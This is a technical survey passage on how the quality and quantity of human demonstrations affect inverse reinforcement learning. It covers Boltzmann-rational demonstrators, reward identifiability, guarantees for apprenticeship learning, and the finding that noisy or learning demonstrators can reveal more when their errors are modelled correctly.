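# How the quality and quantity of demonstrations affect reward learning

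## What is inferred from demonstrations, and how quality and quantity are measured

Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which a program infers what someone is trying to achieve from records of what they do. Engineers use it when a goal is easy to show but hard to write down. Driving is the usual example. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list some of what a driver trades off (following distance, pedestrians, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane) and say they could not assign a weight to each, although both drive competently. Recording a driver is much simpler than specifying those weights. How much a program can then infer depends on how many recordings it has and how well the people in them drive.

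### States, rewards and returns

A person in muddy shoes walks across a room from the door to a desk, with a pale rug in between. The floor tile she stands on is the state, and a step in one of four directions is an action. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is a record of the states she passed through, with or without her actions, and it becomes a demonstration when someone uses it as evidence of what she wants.

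A reward function assigns each state, or each action in a state, a number that measures how good it is. Suppose her reward function gives 10 for reaching the desk, −1 for every step and −5 for treading on the rug. The straight route takes four steps and crosses the rug, while the detour takes six steps and avoids it. The return of a trajectory is the total reward along it, so the straight route returns 10 − 4 − 5 = 1 and the detour returns 10 − 6 = 4. This walk is short enough not to need discounting, but in longer tasks most authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

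The highest expected return she can achieve is 4. If she picks her route by tossing a coin, her expected return is 2.5, so her suboptimality gap, the best achievable expected return minus her own, is 1.5. This gap is the most common measure of "poor behaviour".

### From behaviour back to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy with a high expected return. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as Ng and Russell posed it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), instead extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

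Behavioural cloning does not infer a reward. It trains a policy π to copy the recorded actions, using a standard supervised objective. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) gives this objective as minimising the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs of state s and action a, which makes the recorded actions as likely as possible under the policy.

The two approaches behave differently when something changes. If someone moves the rug, a cloned policy still follows the old detour, which may now cross the rug, whereas a program that has inferred a penalty of 5 for crossing the rug can plan a new route. Abbeel and Ng make the same point about highway driving, where repeating an expert's trajectory is useless because the traffic is different each time. They regard the reward function as the most transferable description of a task.

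That advantage depends on inferring the right reward, which the behaviour never uniquely determines. Recorded detours fit a dislike of the rug and a liking for the tiles by the window equally well. They also fit a reward of zero everywhere, since every route then returns 0 and is equally good. This trivial reward is always a possible solution to the IRL problem, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Any constant reward also makes all routes equally good in the infinite-horizon setting of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026).

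Such reward ambiguity also arises outside degenerate cases. We can assign every tile a number Φ, with 0 for the desk, and add to each step's reward the Φ of the tile she enters minus the Φ of the tile she leaves. Along any route from door to desk, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(door). Every route's total reward changes by the same amount, so no choice between routes changes, although the new reward function may look very different. This is called potential shaping (with discounting, the added term is γΦ(next) − Φ(current)). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that even infinite data from a demonstrator who follows one of the standard noisy models exactly cannot distinguish reward functions that differ only by potential shaping, or by a second kind of change that moves reward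 among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its expected value fixed.

The remaining ambiguity doesn't matter if every reward function that fits the demonstrations has the same best policies in the environment where the program will act. It can matter in a different environment. Skalse and colleagues show that, when the reward may depend on the state an action leads to, the remaining reward functions can assign any expected reward to any action whose consequences differ between the old environment and the new one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, start from the same problem. The rewards that fit the demonstrations (the feasible reward set) may call for different policies once the environment changes, so someone has to choose among them.

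### The link between wanting and doing

Inferring reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two relate, called the behaviour model. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most IRL algorithms use one of three: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality, or causal entropy maximisation, in which the demonstrator gives up some reward to keep her actions random.

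A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each option with a probability that grows exponentially with its value. For whole trajectories ξ with return G(ξ),

P(ξ) = exp(β·G(ξ)) / Σ exp(β·G(ξ′)),

where the sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ she could have produced. The rationality coefficient β sets how sharply she favours the better ones. At β = 0 she chooses at random. If the detour and the straight route are her only options, the detour's lead of 3 gives it a probability of 82% at β = 0.5, 95% at β = 1 and 99.8% at β = 2. Many authors apply the formula one step at a time instead, with the value of each action in place of the return.

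Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a demonstration as a choice from an unspoken menu of all possible trajectories. When an experimenter instead shows a person two trajectories and asks which is better, the menu has two items and the formula shrinks to

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(G(ξ₁) − G(ξ₂)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one item to another rises with the difference in their scores. As β grows without limit, both formulas reduce to the constraint that the chosen trajectory's return is at least as high as that of any alternative.

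Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for the exponential. If an agent's choices fall short of the best by a fixed amount ε on average, and we assume nothing else about her, we take the most random distribution with that average. This is the Boltzmann distribution, and a larger ε gives a smaller β. It is a questionable description of human limits because, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, a perfectly Boltzmann agent would have to know the exact value of every action to err in the right proportions.

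β and the reward enter the formula only as a product, so a walker with strong preferences and a low β behaves exactly like one with weak preferences and a high β. Researchers therefore have to fix either β or the scale of the reward independently of the data.

### Poor in what way?

Belkhale and colleagues found that writers on imitation learning use "data quality" interchangeably for the expert's skill and for how much of the state space the data cover. For reward learning, even skill is too coarse a category, because random slips and systematic mistakes have opposite effects as data accumulate.

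β describes random error. Suppose the program is weighing two hypotheses, that the rug carries a penalty of 5 and that it carries none. Without the penalty, the straight route returns 6 and the detour still returns 4. At β = 1, the probability of a detour is 95% with the penalty and 12% without it, so one observed detour multiplies the odds in favour of the penalty by 8. At β = 0.1, the probabilities are 57% and 45%, and the same detour multiplies the odds by less than 1.3. Averaged over the trips each walker actually makes, one trip at β = 1 provides about as much evidence, measured in log-odds, as sixty at β = 0.1. Each careless trip provides little evidence, but it favours the true hypothesis on average, so sixty careless trips can replace a careful one if the program has the right β.

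With systematic error, by contrast, more data make the inference worse. Suppose the room is dark and she walks straight across the rug every time because she does not know it is there. If a program assumes β = 1 and that she has full knowledge of the room, each trip multiplies the odds that the rug carries no penalty by almost 19. After ten trips, the odds in favour of this wrong answer are trillions to one.

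*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model can predict that person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value. In another example, a person ends up at a doughnut shop on two trips out of three and at a vegetarian café on the third. A model that allowed for temptation growing as the doughnuts get closer assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A model without that allowance inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

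Even flawless demonstrations can have narrow coverage. If every recorded walk begins at the door, the data contain no information about the far corner of the room. The damage is clearest for cloning, because a small error takes the copied policy to a tile where the demonstrator never stood. The policy has nothing to copy there, so its next error is likely to be larger. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that a low error on the recorded actions does not guarantee success when the robot acts for itself. A learned reward can help in unvisited places, but only to the extent that it generalizes from the visited ones.

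Belkhale and colleagues found that greater diversity of states in a dataset was not always associated with success, and that in several sets of human demonstrations, less consistent actions at each state were often associated with worse policies. They propose defining a dataset's quality by how closely the states the trained policy visits match those the expert visits, which makes quality depend on the learning algorithm. This definition suits imitation better than reward learning, because a dataset can score perfectly when the policy faithfully copies a bad demonstrator.

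### More of what?

The simplest measure of quantity is the number of trajectories. More trajectories from the same person in the same room average out random mistakes, but they don't correct systematic ones or resolve the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues describe.

Adding demonstrators can help with one person's habits if the others do not share them. Adding tasks helps with ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues note that data from several environments could rule out rewards that no amount of data from one environment can. For example, if the rug is moved, a walker who likes the window and a walker who dislikes the rug no longer take the same route. For robots, *Physical AI* similarly distinguishes variety across environments and objects from repetition under the same conditions.

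Ranking twelve trajectories from worst to best yields 66 pairwise comparisons, so the number of comparisons can overstate how much data was collected. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many separate trajectories and judgements the comparisons came from.

### What counts as success

One way to judge the outcome is to measure the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* measures the largest error in any single entry of the reward function. For demonstrators who satisfy an assumption such as Boltzmann rationality, it bounds this error in terms of how often they visit each state. This test is demanding and can be unfair, because a reward function that differs from the true one only by potential shaping may be far from it by this measure yet lead to identical behaviour.

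Another method is to train a policy on the inferred reward and measure the policy's return under the true reward. Users of the system care about this return, at least while the environment stays the same. However, it depends on both the quality of the inference and the success of the training that follows.

The third standard is whether the learner gets about as much return as the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng showed that a program can meet this standard without finding her reward. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, such as "on the rug" or "at the desk", with unknown weights w. The expected return of a policy is then w·μ, where μ lists the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. Their algorithm estimates the demonstrator's μ from her trajectories. It then repeatedly picks weights under which her return is higher than that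 of every policy found so far, computes the best policy for those weights, and stops when some random mixture of its policies has a μ within ε of hers. Because the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the mixture's expected return is also within ε of hers, whatever the true weights are.

They also counted the trajectories. For the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ,

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

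is enough. With three features, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 1 on returns that can reach 10, and 95% confidence, that comes to about 2,900 trajectories, and halving the tolerance quadruples the number. Worst-case bounds of this sort are usually generous. What stands out in the formula is an absence: the demonstrator's suboptimality gap appears nowhere in it. Matching a bad driver takes no more data than matching a good one, and a learner that matches a demonstrator with a gap of 1.5 has a gap of about 1.5 as well.

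### Inheriting the demonstrator's level

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, describe the inability to outperform the demonstrator as a critical flaw of the IRL methods of the time. They attribute it to the methods' search for a reward under which the demonstrator appears near-optimal. If a demonstrator always cuts across the rug, such a method infers a reward with little or no penalty for crossing it, and the best policy for that reward also cuts across the rug. Further training then has nothing left to improve, and more data of the same kind does not take the method past the demonstrator's level.

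A learned policy usually inherits the demonstrator's flaws, but not always. *SPLASH!* (2025) and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) both acknowledge that a recovered reward can lead to a better policy than the demonstrator's own. In the Boltzmann model, for example, a walker who takes the detour on 60% of her trips averages 2.8. A program that treats her other trips as mistakes infers that the detour is better, takes it every time and gets 4. This fails if she takes the worse route more often than the better one. Kim and colleagues explain that fitting a reward by maximum likelihood tends to give higher reward to whatever the demonstrators visit often. Brown and colleagues likewise describe such methods as robust only to limited and occasional mistakes.

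*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) keeps Abbeel and Ng's weighted sum of features but assumes that the sign of each feature is known. The program is given the information that speed is good and collisions are bad, but not how much either matters. The weights are then non-negative and, by convention, sum to 1.

They set the problem up as a game. The learner picks a policy, or a random mixture of policies, and an opponent picks the weights that make the learner look worst relative to the expert. Let v* be the margin over the expert that the learner can secure against the worst weights. It is never negative, because by von Neumann's minimax theorem the learner may as well choose after seeing the weights, and for fixed weights some policy is at least as good as the expert's. Their algorithm starts with equal weights and computes the best policy for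 them. It then shrinks the weights of the features on which that policy compares well with the expert, shifts attention to the others, and repeats. The final policy is a random choice among all those computed along the way. With enough rounds and enough trajectories, its expected return V satisfies, with high probability,

V(learner) ≥ V(expert) + v* − ε.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee bounds the learner's performance on both sides, so that, in Syed and Schapire's words, the learner does almost as well as the expert but "also almost as badly". Syed and Schapire's own guarantee doesn't limit how far the learner can surpass the expert. Brown and colleagues overstate it as a guarantee of outperforming the demonstrator. The theorem guarantees a gain only when v* is above zero, which requires a policy that beats the expert on every feature at once.

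Syed and Schapire tried both methods in a small simulation of a three-lane highway, with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove as fast as possible and did not care about collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and go off the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
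| Abbeel and Ng's method | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method, no demonstrator | medium | 0 | 0 |

No policy can beat the fast demonstrator on speed, so v* is zero there, and the theorem does not guarantee the halved collision rate seen in the experiment. With the bad demonstrator, the theorem does guarantee an improvement, but the policy has the same figures as the one the algorithm found with no demonstrations. The improvement came from the signs of the features, and the demonstrations made no visible contribution.

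The guarantee of outperforming the expert also disappears when the designer does not know whether a feature is good or bad. The designer can enter such a feature twice, once as it is and once negated, but no policy can beat the expert on both copies. Then v* falls to zero, and the method guarantees only matching the expert's performance. To guarantee more, a method needs information beyond the demonstrations, such as the signs of the features or, as in Brown and colleagues' work, a ranking of the trajectories from worst to best.

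## Noisy demonstrators can reveal more than perfect ones

A walker who takes the detour on every trip gives stronger evidence that she minds crossing the rug than one who takes it on 95% of her trips, who in turn gives stronger evidence than one who wanders at random. But to find out how much a walker minds, an observer also needs to see her occasional trips across the rug, because the more she minds, the fewer of them she makes.

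### How much one choice reveals

A case with only two options shows the effect in numbers (the calculations are the author's own). A demonstrator chooses repeatedly between a and b, and a is worth θ more to her than b. The observer knows her β but not θ. Under the Boltzmann model she chooses a with probability

p = σ(βθ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)).

Suppose that θ is in fact 1. Fisher information measures how sharply the probabilities of what we observe change with the unknown quantity. For θ it comes to

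I = β²·p(1 − p)

per choice, and after n choices the standard error of a good estimate is roughly 1/√(nI). The factor β² favours careful demonstrators, whose choices respond more strongly to a given change in θ. The factor p(1 − p) favours careless ones, because it falls towards zero as choices become predictable. The product peaks at about 0.44 near β = 2.4, where she picks the better option 92% of the time.

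| β | Chance of choosing a | Information per choice | Choices to estimate θ with a standard error of 0.1 | Choices to tell which option is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0025 | 40,100 | 2,401 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 509 | 29 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 0.439 | 228 | 9 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.166 | 602 | 7 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | 22,000 | 6 |

For the same precision, a demonstrator with β = 0.1 has to make about 176 times as many choices as one with β = 2.4, and a demonstrator with β = 10 about 97 times as many. The near-perfect demonstrator is therefore almost as poor a source of information about θ as the near-random one. At β = 10, she picks b about once in 22,000 choices. If θ were 2, she would pick it about once in half a billion, but an observer who watched a hundred choices would almost certainly see only a's in both cases. The table slightly understates the problem at β = 10,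 because 22,000 choices contain one b on average and sometimes none, and without a b the data put no upper limit on θ.

The last column is for an easier problem, in which the observer only wants to know which option is better and goes with the majority of the demonstrator's choices. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority is wrong after n choices with probability at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²), and the column gives the n that brings this bound down to 5%. The bound overstates how many choices are needed (at β = 10, one is enough), but it ranks the demonstrators correctly. A more careful demonstrator is always better for this problem, so the best quality of demonstrator depends on what the observer wants to learn.

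The ideal β also depends on the size of the difference. The peak is at βθ = 2.4, so if a were worth 0.24 more than b, the ideal β would be 10. When someone faces many choices, some with small differences in value and some with large ones, no single β makes all of them informative.

Statisticians see the same effect in dose–response studies. In a logistic model, the review *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* gives the information each subject provides about the slope of the curve as x²·p(1 − p), where x is the dose and p is the probability of a response. Here β takes the place of the dose. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that a dose provides little information when nearly everyone responds to it the same way, and recommends doses on the two shoulders of the curve, where a small change still shifts the response. An experimenter can't set a person's β like a dose, but can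 offer that person options close enough in value that she sometimes picks the worse one.

### What flawless behaviour leaves open

A flawless demonstrator's choices supply only inequalities, and more inequalities of the same kind stop helping at some point. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Each time an optimal demonstrator takes action a in state s, the observer learns that

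w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

for every alternative b, where w is the list of weights and μ(s, a) lists the expected discounted feature totals if she takes a and then follows her policy. Each inequality cuts the space of possible weights in half. Once the observer has seen what she does in every state, the surviving region is as small as it will ever get.

Some flawless demonstrations narrow down the possible reward weights much faster than others. In Brown and Niekum's example, a grid of six cells has white cells and one grey cell, and the demonstrator dislikes grey more. One optimal path shows that grey is no better than white, but she could still dislike both equally. Another, which starts in the top right corner, narrows down the weights as much as her complete policy would.

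Brown and Niekum prove that any non-constant reward function the demonstrations don't rule out leads to a policy as good as the demonstrator's in the same environment. The argument for noisy demonstrators therefore depends on wanting to use the reward in a different environment.

### Systematic errors can help too

Random errors are the simplest kind of imperfection. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked whether systematic errors can also help an observer who understands them. They used simulated demonstrators because an experimenter cannot choose how a real person is irrational and has no independent record of that person's true reward.

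Their starting point was the Bellman update, a standard way to compute an optimal policy:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′|s, a)·[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The value of a state is the value of its best action, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states s′. Repeating the update until the values converge gives the rational demonstrator. Chan and colleagues then changed one part of the formula at a time to produce different errors, with a parameter setting the strength of each.

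| Type of demonstrator | What she does differently |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Replaces the maximum with an average weighted towards better actions, and chooses at random in the same proportions |
| Illusion of control | Raises each transition probability to the power n and rescales, so that a large n makes likely outcomes look certain |
| Optimist or pessimist | Overrates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
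| Prospect bias | Perceives gains and losses on a logarithmic scale and gives losses a weight c |
| Extremal | Cares about the best moment of a trajectory more than the total |
| Myopic discounter | Uses too low a γ |
| Myopic planner | Performs only h updates, so she looks h steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounter | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

The first test used 20 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions each. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched the demonstrator for 3, 15 or 30 steps and performed an exact Bayesian update with the correct model of the demonstrator. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, the average of −log P(θ*|ξ), where θ* is the true reward function and ξ is the trajectory. The score is 4.16 for an observer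 that considers all 64 functions equally likely and 0 for one that is certain of the true function.

Given enough data, every type except prospect bias had at least one setting at which the observer did better than with the rational demonstrator. The advantage grew with trajectory length. At 30 steps, the best demonstrator was a fairly strong optimist (ω = 3.16), followed by one who underrated her control over events (n = 0.1) and a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 10. These rankings use each type's best setting. Many other settings, particularly extreme ones, made inference worse, so the experiment shows that errors can help but gives little evidence of how often they do.

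A small grid shows where the extra information comes from. It has one hole, with a penalty of 10, and two cells with rewards between 0 and 4. One move in five slips sideways. In one layout, the rational demonstrator always goes around the hole to the larger reward, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0. A demonstrator who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth more than 0, so its choice reveals whether that reward is worth anything. In some cells next to the hole, the rational demonstrator backs away regardless of the rewards, while the optimist risks moving towards whichever reward is larger.

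Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver who wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars without losing speed. The observer had to work out which of four possible weights she gave to speed. She planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the observer knew how many. A second inference method estimated the weights of all the features directly. The last two rows show how closely the direction of its estimate matched that of the true weights, and the return a car got when it optimised that estimate (1 is the best possible).

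| Result | Driver plans 3 steps ahead | Driver plans 5 steps ahead | Driver plans 7 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
| Information gained | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
| Similarity to true weights | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| Return | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

With four equally likely weights, an observer who learns nothing scores 1.386. The most far-sighted driver merges in much the same way whatever her weight on speed, so the observer learns practically nothing from watching her. The short-sighted drivers merge if they care little about speed and swerve off the road to overtake if they care a lot. The gain of 0.696 is almost exactly what the observer would get from the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds (ln 2 = 0.693), and 0.562 is what the observer would get from telling one weight from the other three. So even the most informative driver only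 let the observer sort the four weights into two groups. The last two rows are less reliable because Chan and colleagues started the second method's search at the true weights to keep it from getting stuck.

### Proofs with unlimited data

To state the result in general, Chan and colleagues measure how much a demonstrator's policy reveals by the mutual information between the reward function θ and the policy d(θ) that she follows when she has that reward:

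I(θ; d(θ)) = H(θ) − H(θ|d(θ)).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the formula gives the uncertainty about the reward before seeing the policy minus the uncertainty after. No inference procedure can reduce log loss by more than this amount relative to the prior.

Their first proof uses an environment in which one action always earns θ, a positive number, and every other action earns nothing. The rational demonstrator takes the rewarded action for every θ, so her policy carries no information about θ. A demonstrator who instead follows a different policy for each possible θ reveals its value exactly. With |A| actions and |S| states there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies, so her choice of policy can convey at most |S|·log|A|, or ten bits in an environment with ten states and two actions. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this demonstrator is contrived, since she is signalling θ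 and makes no attempt to earn reward.

The second proof replaces her with a Boltzmann demonstrator. The environment has one state and two actions, with rewards θ and 0, where θ is a whole number from 1 up to some maximum. A rational demonstrator always takes the first action, so she reveals nothing about θ. The Boltzmann demonstrator takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for each θ, so her policy again identifies θ exactly. Raising the maximum makes the gap between the two demonstrators as large as we like.

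This is the two-option example from above, but the theorem assumes that the observer knows the demonstrator's probabilities exactly, which would take unlimited data. At β = 1, a demonstrator with θ = 20 chooses the worse option about once in half a billion choices, so telling θ = 20 from θ = 21 would take far too many demonstrations to be practical. The policy is "arbitrarily more informative", but a realistic number of demonstrations may capture very little of that extra information.

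A third proof shows when the missing information matters. In the original environment, action 1 leads to a state with reward θ and action 2 to a state with reward −1, so a rational demonstrator always chooses action 1. In a new environment, action 1 gives a reward of 0, and action 2 is a gamble that gives θ with probability 2/7 and −1 otherwise. The gamble's expected reward is (2θ − 5)/7, so action 2 is the worse choice at θ = 2 and the better one at θ = 3. Acting optimally across a series of such gambles with different odds requires knowing θ exactly. Watching the rational demonstrator in the original environment does not help with any of them.

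### The wrong model does more harm than the error

In all these results, the observer knows what kind of mistakes the demonstrator makes. Chan and colleagues also tested an observer who always assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 10, regardless of how the demonstrator actually behaved. Using the wrong model hurt inference much more than switching between types of demonstrator did when the model was correct. In some cases, the observer would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its prior. The driving task gave the same result.

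On the grid, a demonstrator who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't see the bigger one farther away. The Boltzmann observer assumes she has seen both, and infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

An approximate model was often good enough to avoid the worst of this. An observer who knew the type of error but misjudged its strength usually did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. So did an observer who confused the two kinds of myopia, attributing a low γ to a demonstrator with a short planning horizon or the reverse. Chan and colleagues accept, though, that benefiting from irrationality requires a precise model. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, which would at least make the type of error known in advance. They did not test this with real people, and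 a person asked to plan badly might not do so in the way the model assumes.

### Watching someone learn

The demonstrators so far make the same kind of mistake for ever. Someone new to a task makes mistakes that die out, and an observer can learn from when they do. (Ranking trajectories by how late in training they occurred is a cruder use of the same information.)

In an example from *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020), one action usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are swapped. At ε = ½, the action has no effect on which fruit she gets, so an experienced demonstrator's choices reveal nothing about her taste. A beginner does not know this yet. If she gets an apple and then tries the other action, she probably wanted a banana. Her first choice is random, so it reveals nothing, but her reaction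 to the result is equally informative at every ε.

Learners can even reveal differences between reward functions that no amount of data from a settled Boltzmann demonstrator would, such as potential shaping. Giles and Chan built four reward functions that differ only in this way and simulated a learner who starts with all her value estimates at zero and revises them after each trajectory. Her early estimates depend on the rewards she has received, which shaping changes. Over 500 trajectories with β = 5, an observer who knew her learning rule became practically certain of the true reward function, while data from the settled demonstrator did not change the observer's beliefs. In a less artificial grid task, the learner was more informative at β = 2 and the settled demonstrator at β = 10.

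Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, turned the idea into guarantees for the multi-armed bandit, the simplest setting in which someone has to explore. Picture a row of slot machines, or arms, each of which pays out at random around its own mean. The demonstrator does not know the means. For T rounds she picks an arm, sees the payout and tries to lose as little as possible compared with always playing the best arm. Her expected loss is her regret,

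E[R] = Σ Δᵢ·E[nᵢ],

where Δᵢ is the gap between the mean of arm i and that of the best arm, and nᵢ is the number of times she plays arm i. The observer sees which arms she plays but none of the payouts, and has to estimate the mean of every arm. Guo and colleagues let it know the mean of the best arm, though not which arm that is, because adding a constant to every arm would leave her behaviour unchanged.

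They first prove a limit that applies to any demonstrator and any estimator. Take a bandit whose arms pay 0 or 1, with means between ¼ and ¾, and one of its inferior arms i. There is always a second bandit, identical except for the mean of arm i, such that on at least one of the two the expected error for arm i is at least

(1/16)·min(1/√E[nᵢ], 1).

The proof depends on whether an observer could tell the two bandits apart. They differ only in what arm i pays, so the only evidence comes from rounds in which the demonstrator plays that arm, and n payouts can't reliably reveal a shift much smaller than 1/√n. This limit applies even to an observer who sees the payouts, so it also applies to one who sees only her choices. Halving the lower bound on the error therefore takes four times as many plays of the arm.

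A demonstrator has to explore for an observer to recover the gaps between the arms' rewards, but exploration alone isn't enough. Guo and colleagues describe a demonstrator who plays arms at random for about the first T^(2/3) of T rounds and then commits to the one with the best rewards. Her regret grows more slowly than T, so she counts as a competent learner. But her exploration is the same whatever the rewards are, so her choices reveal only which arm did best. An observer can recover the gaps only if when she gives up on an arm depends on how bad it is.

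Two well-known algorithms have this property. The first, successive arm elimination, plays all the remaining arms in turn. After t plays of each, it drops any arm whose average payout is more than 2C below the best average, where in the standard version

C = √(2·log T / t).

The observer notes when the demonstrator last plays an arm. The gap between the averages was under 2C just before that play and over 2C just after it, so 2C at that moment is a good estimate of the gap. With T = 10,000, the estimated gap is 0.43 for an arm dropped after 400 plays and 0.21 for one dropped after 1,600.

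The second algorithm, upper confidence bound (UCB), never permanently drops an arm. Each round it plays the arm with the highest sum of average payout and a bonus, C. Here t counts only the plays of that arm, so rarely played arms get a larger bonus. When the demonstrator switches from arm i to her favourite, the two arms' sums must be nearly equal. The gap in average payout is then close to the difference between their bonuses, which the observer can compute from the play counts. If she has played arm i 100 times and her favourite 9,000 times at the last such switch, the estimated gap is 0.43 − 0.05 = 0.38.

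For both algorithms, Guo and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most a constant times

√(log(E[nᵢ]·√K) / E[nᵢ]),

where K is the number of arms and T is large enough for the most-played arm to be the best one. Apart from the logarithm, this matches the lower bound. It is also close to what the observer would achieve by averaging the actual payouts, which it never sees. The result does depend on knowing the algorithm. If the observer knows its form but not the constant in C, it can still estimate the gaps up to a common scale, which is enough to say that one arm is twice as far behind as another. Simply counting plays, without using their timing, does not give estimates that converge.

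With two arms, the regret is the gap times the number of plays of the worse arm, so the error shrinks in proportion to √(Δ/E[R]). An observer can therefore estimate the worse arm more precisely when the demonstrator loses more while learning. In simulations of UCB with extra exploration, Guo and colleagues found that squared error fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to regret. With four arms, the worst arms were the hardest to estimate, since the demonstrator abandons them first. The method also recovered battery lifetimes under 20 charging protocols from the sequence of protocols that a simulated UCB experimenter chose to test, and its errors fell as the sequence grew longer. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) later extended the approach to bandits with many related arms and tested it on film ratings.

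A demonstrator who finds the best arm at once is a poor teacher by this standard. She plays the others once or never, so the lower bound on the error stays at 1/16 however long she continues. Efficient learners are only a little better, because they play an inferior arm a number of times that grows like log T. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) points out that the lower bound therefore falls only like 1/√(log T). Watching for a million rounds instead of a thousand reduces it by less than a third.

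Petriconi and colleagues instead try to recover the demonstrator's own running estimates of the gaps, which may be wrong. They consider learners who choose arms at random, with probabilities that depend on those estimates and on how uncertain the estimates are. An observer who can work out the probabilities, for instance from batches of rounds in which they stay fixed, can convert them back into the estimates. This works while the learner is still dividing her plays among the arms. Once she settles on one, the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and a tiny error in a probability becomes a large error in the gap. The demonstrator with β = 10 needed so many choices for the same reason.

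## When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Noisy demonstrators were informative in the last section because the observer knew how they made their mistakes. With real people, the observer has to guess how they make mistakes. Chan and colleagues found that a wrong guess can be worse than ignoring the demonstrations, and more data do not fix the problem.

Suppose a demonstrator chooses repeatedly between two options and picks the worse one 60% of the time, perhaps because it is closer to hand (the example and its arithmetic are the author's own). The learner assumes that she errs only 5% of the time, so it infers that the option she picks more often is better. The probability that this inference is wrong is 75% after 11 choices and 98% after 101.

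If she instead picks the better option 60% of the time, more data raise the same learner's probability of being right from 75% to 98%, even though its model of her is still badly wrong. She errs eight times as often as the model assumes.

More demonstrations reduce the error that comes from seeing only a sample of a person's choices, but not the error that comes from modeling the person wrongly. The sampling error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of choices. Suppose the learner fits a Boltzmann model with β = 1 to the first demonstrator, who picks the better option 40% of the time, to estimate how much more that option is worth to her. The estimate settles at ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, whatever the true difference. The standard error falls from 0.20 after 101 choices to 0.02 after 10,000, so the confidence interval narrows around a value with the wrong sign.

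A learner that knew the demonstrator errs 60% of the time would count each choice as evidence for the other option, and it would be right as often as this one is wrong. But the learner can't infer this error rate from the choices alone. A 60–40 split in favor of the first option fits equally well with someone who prefers that option and errs 40% of the time and someone who prefers the second and errs 60% of the time.

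### Behaviour fixes only a pairing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this ambiguity affects all behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all her skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). They assume the observer knows exactly what she would do in every state, so more data would add nothing.

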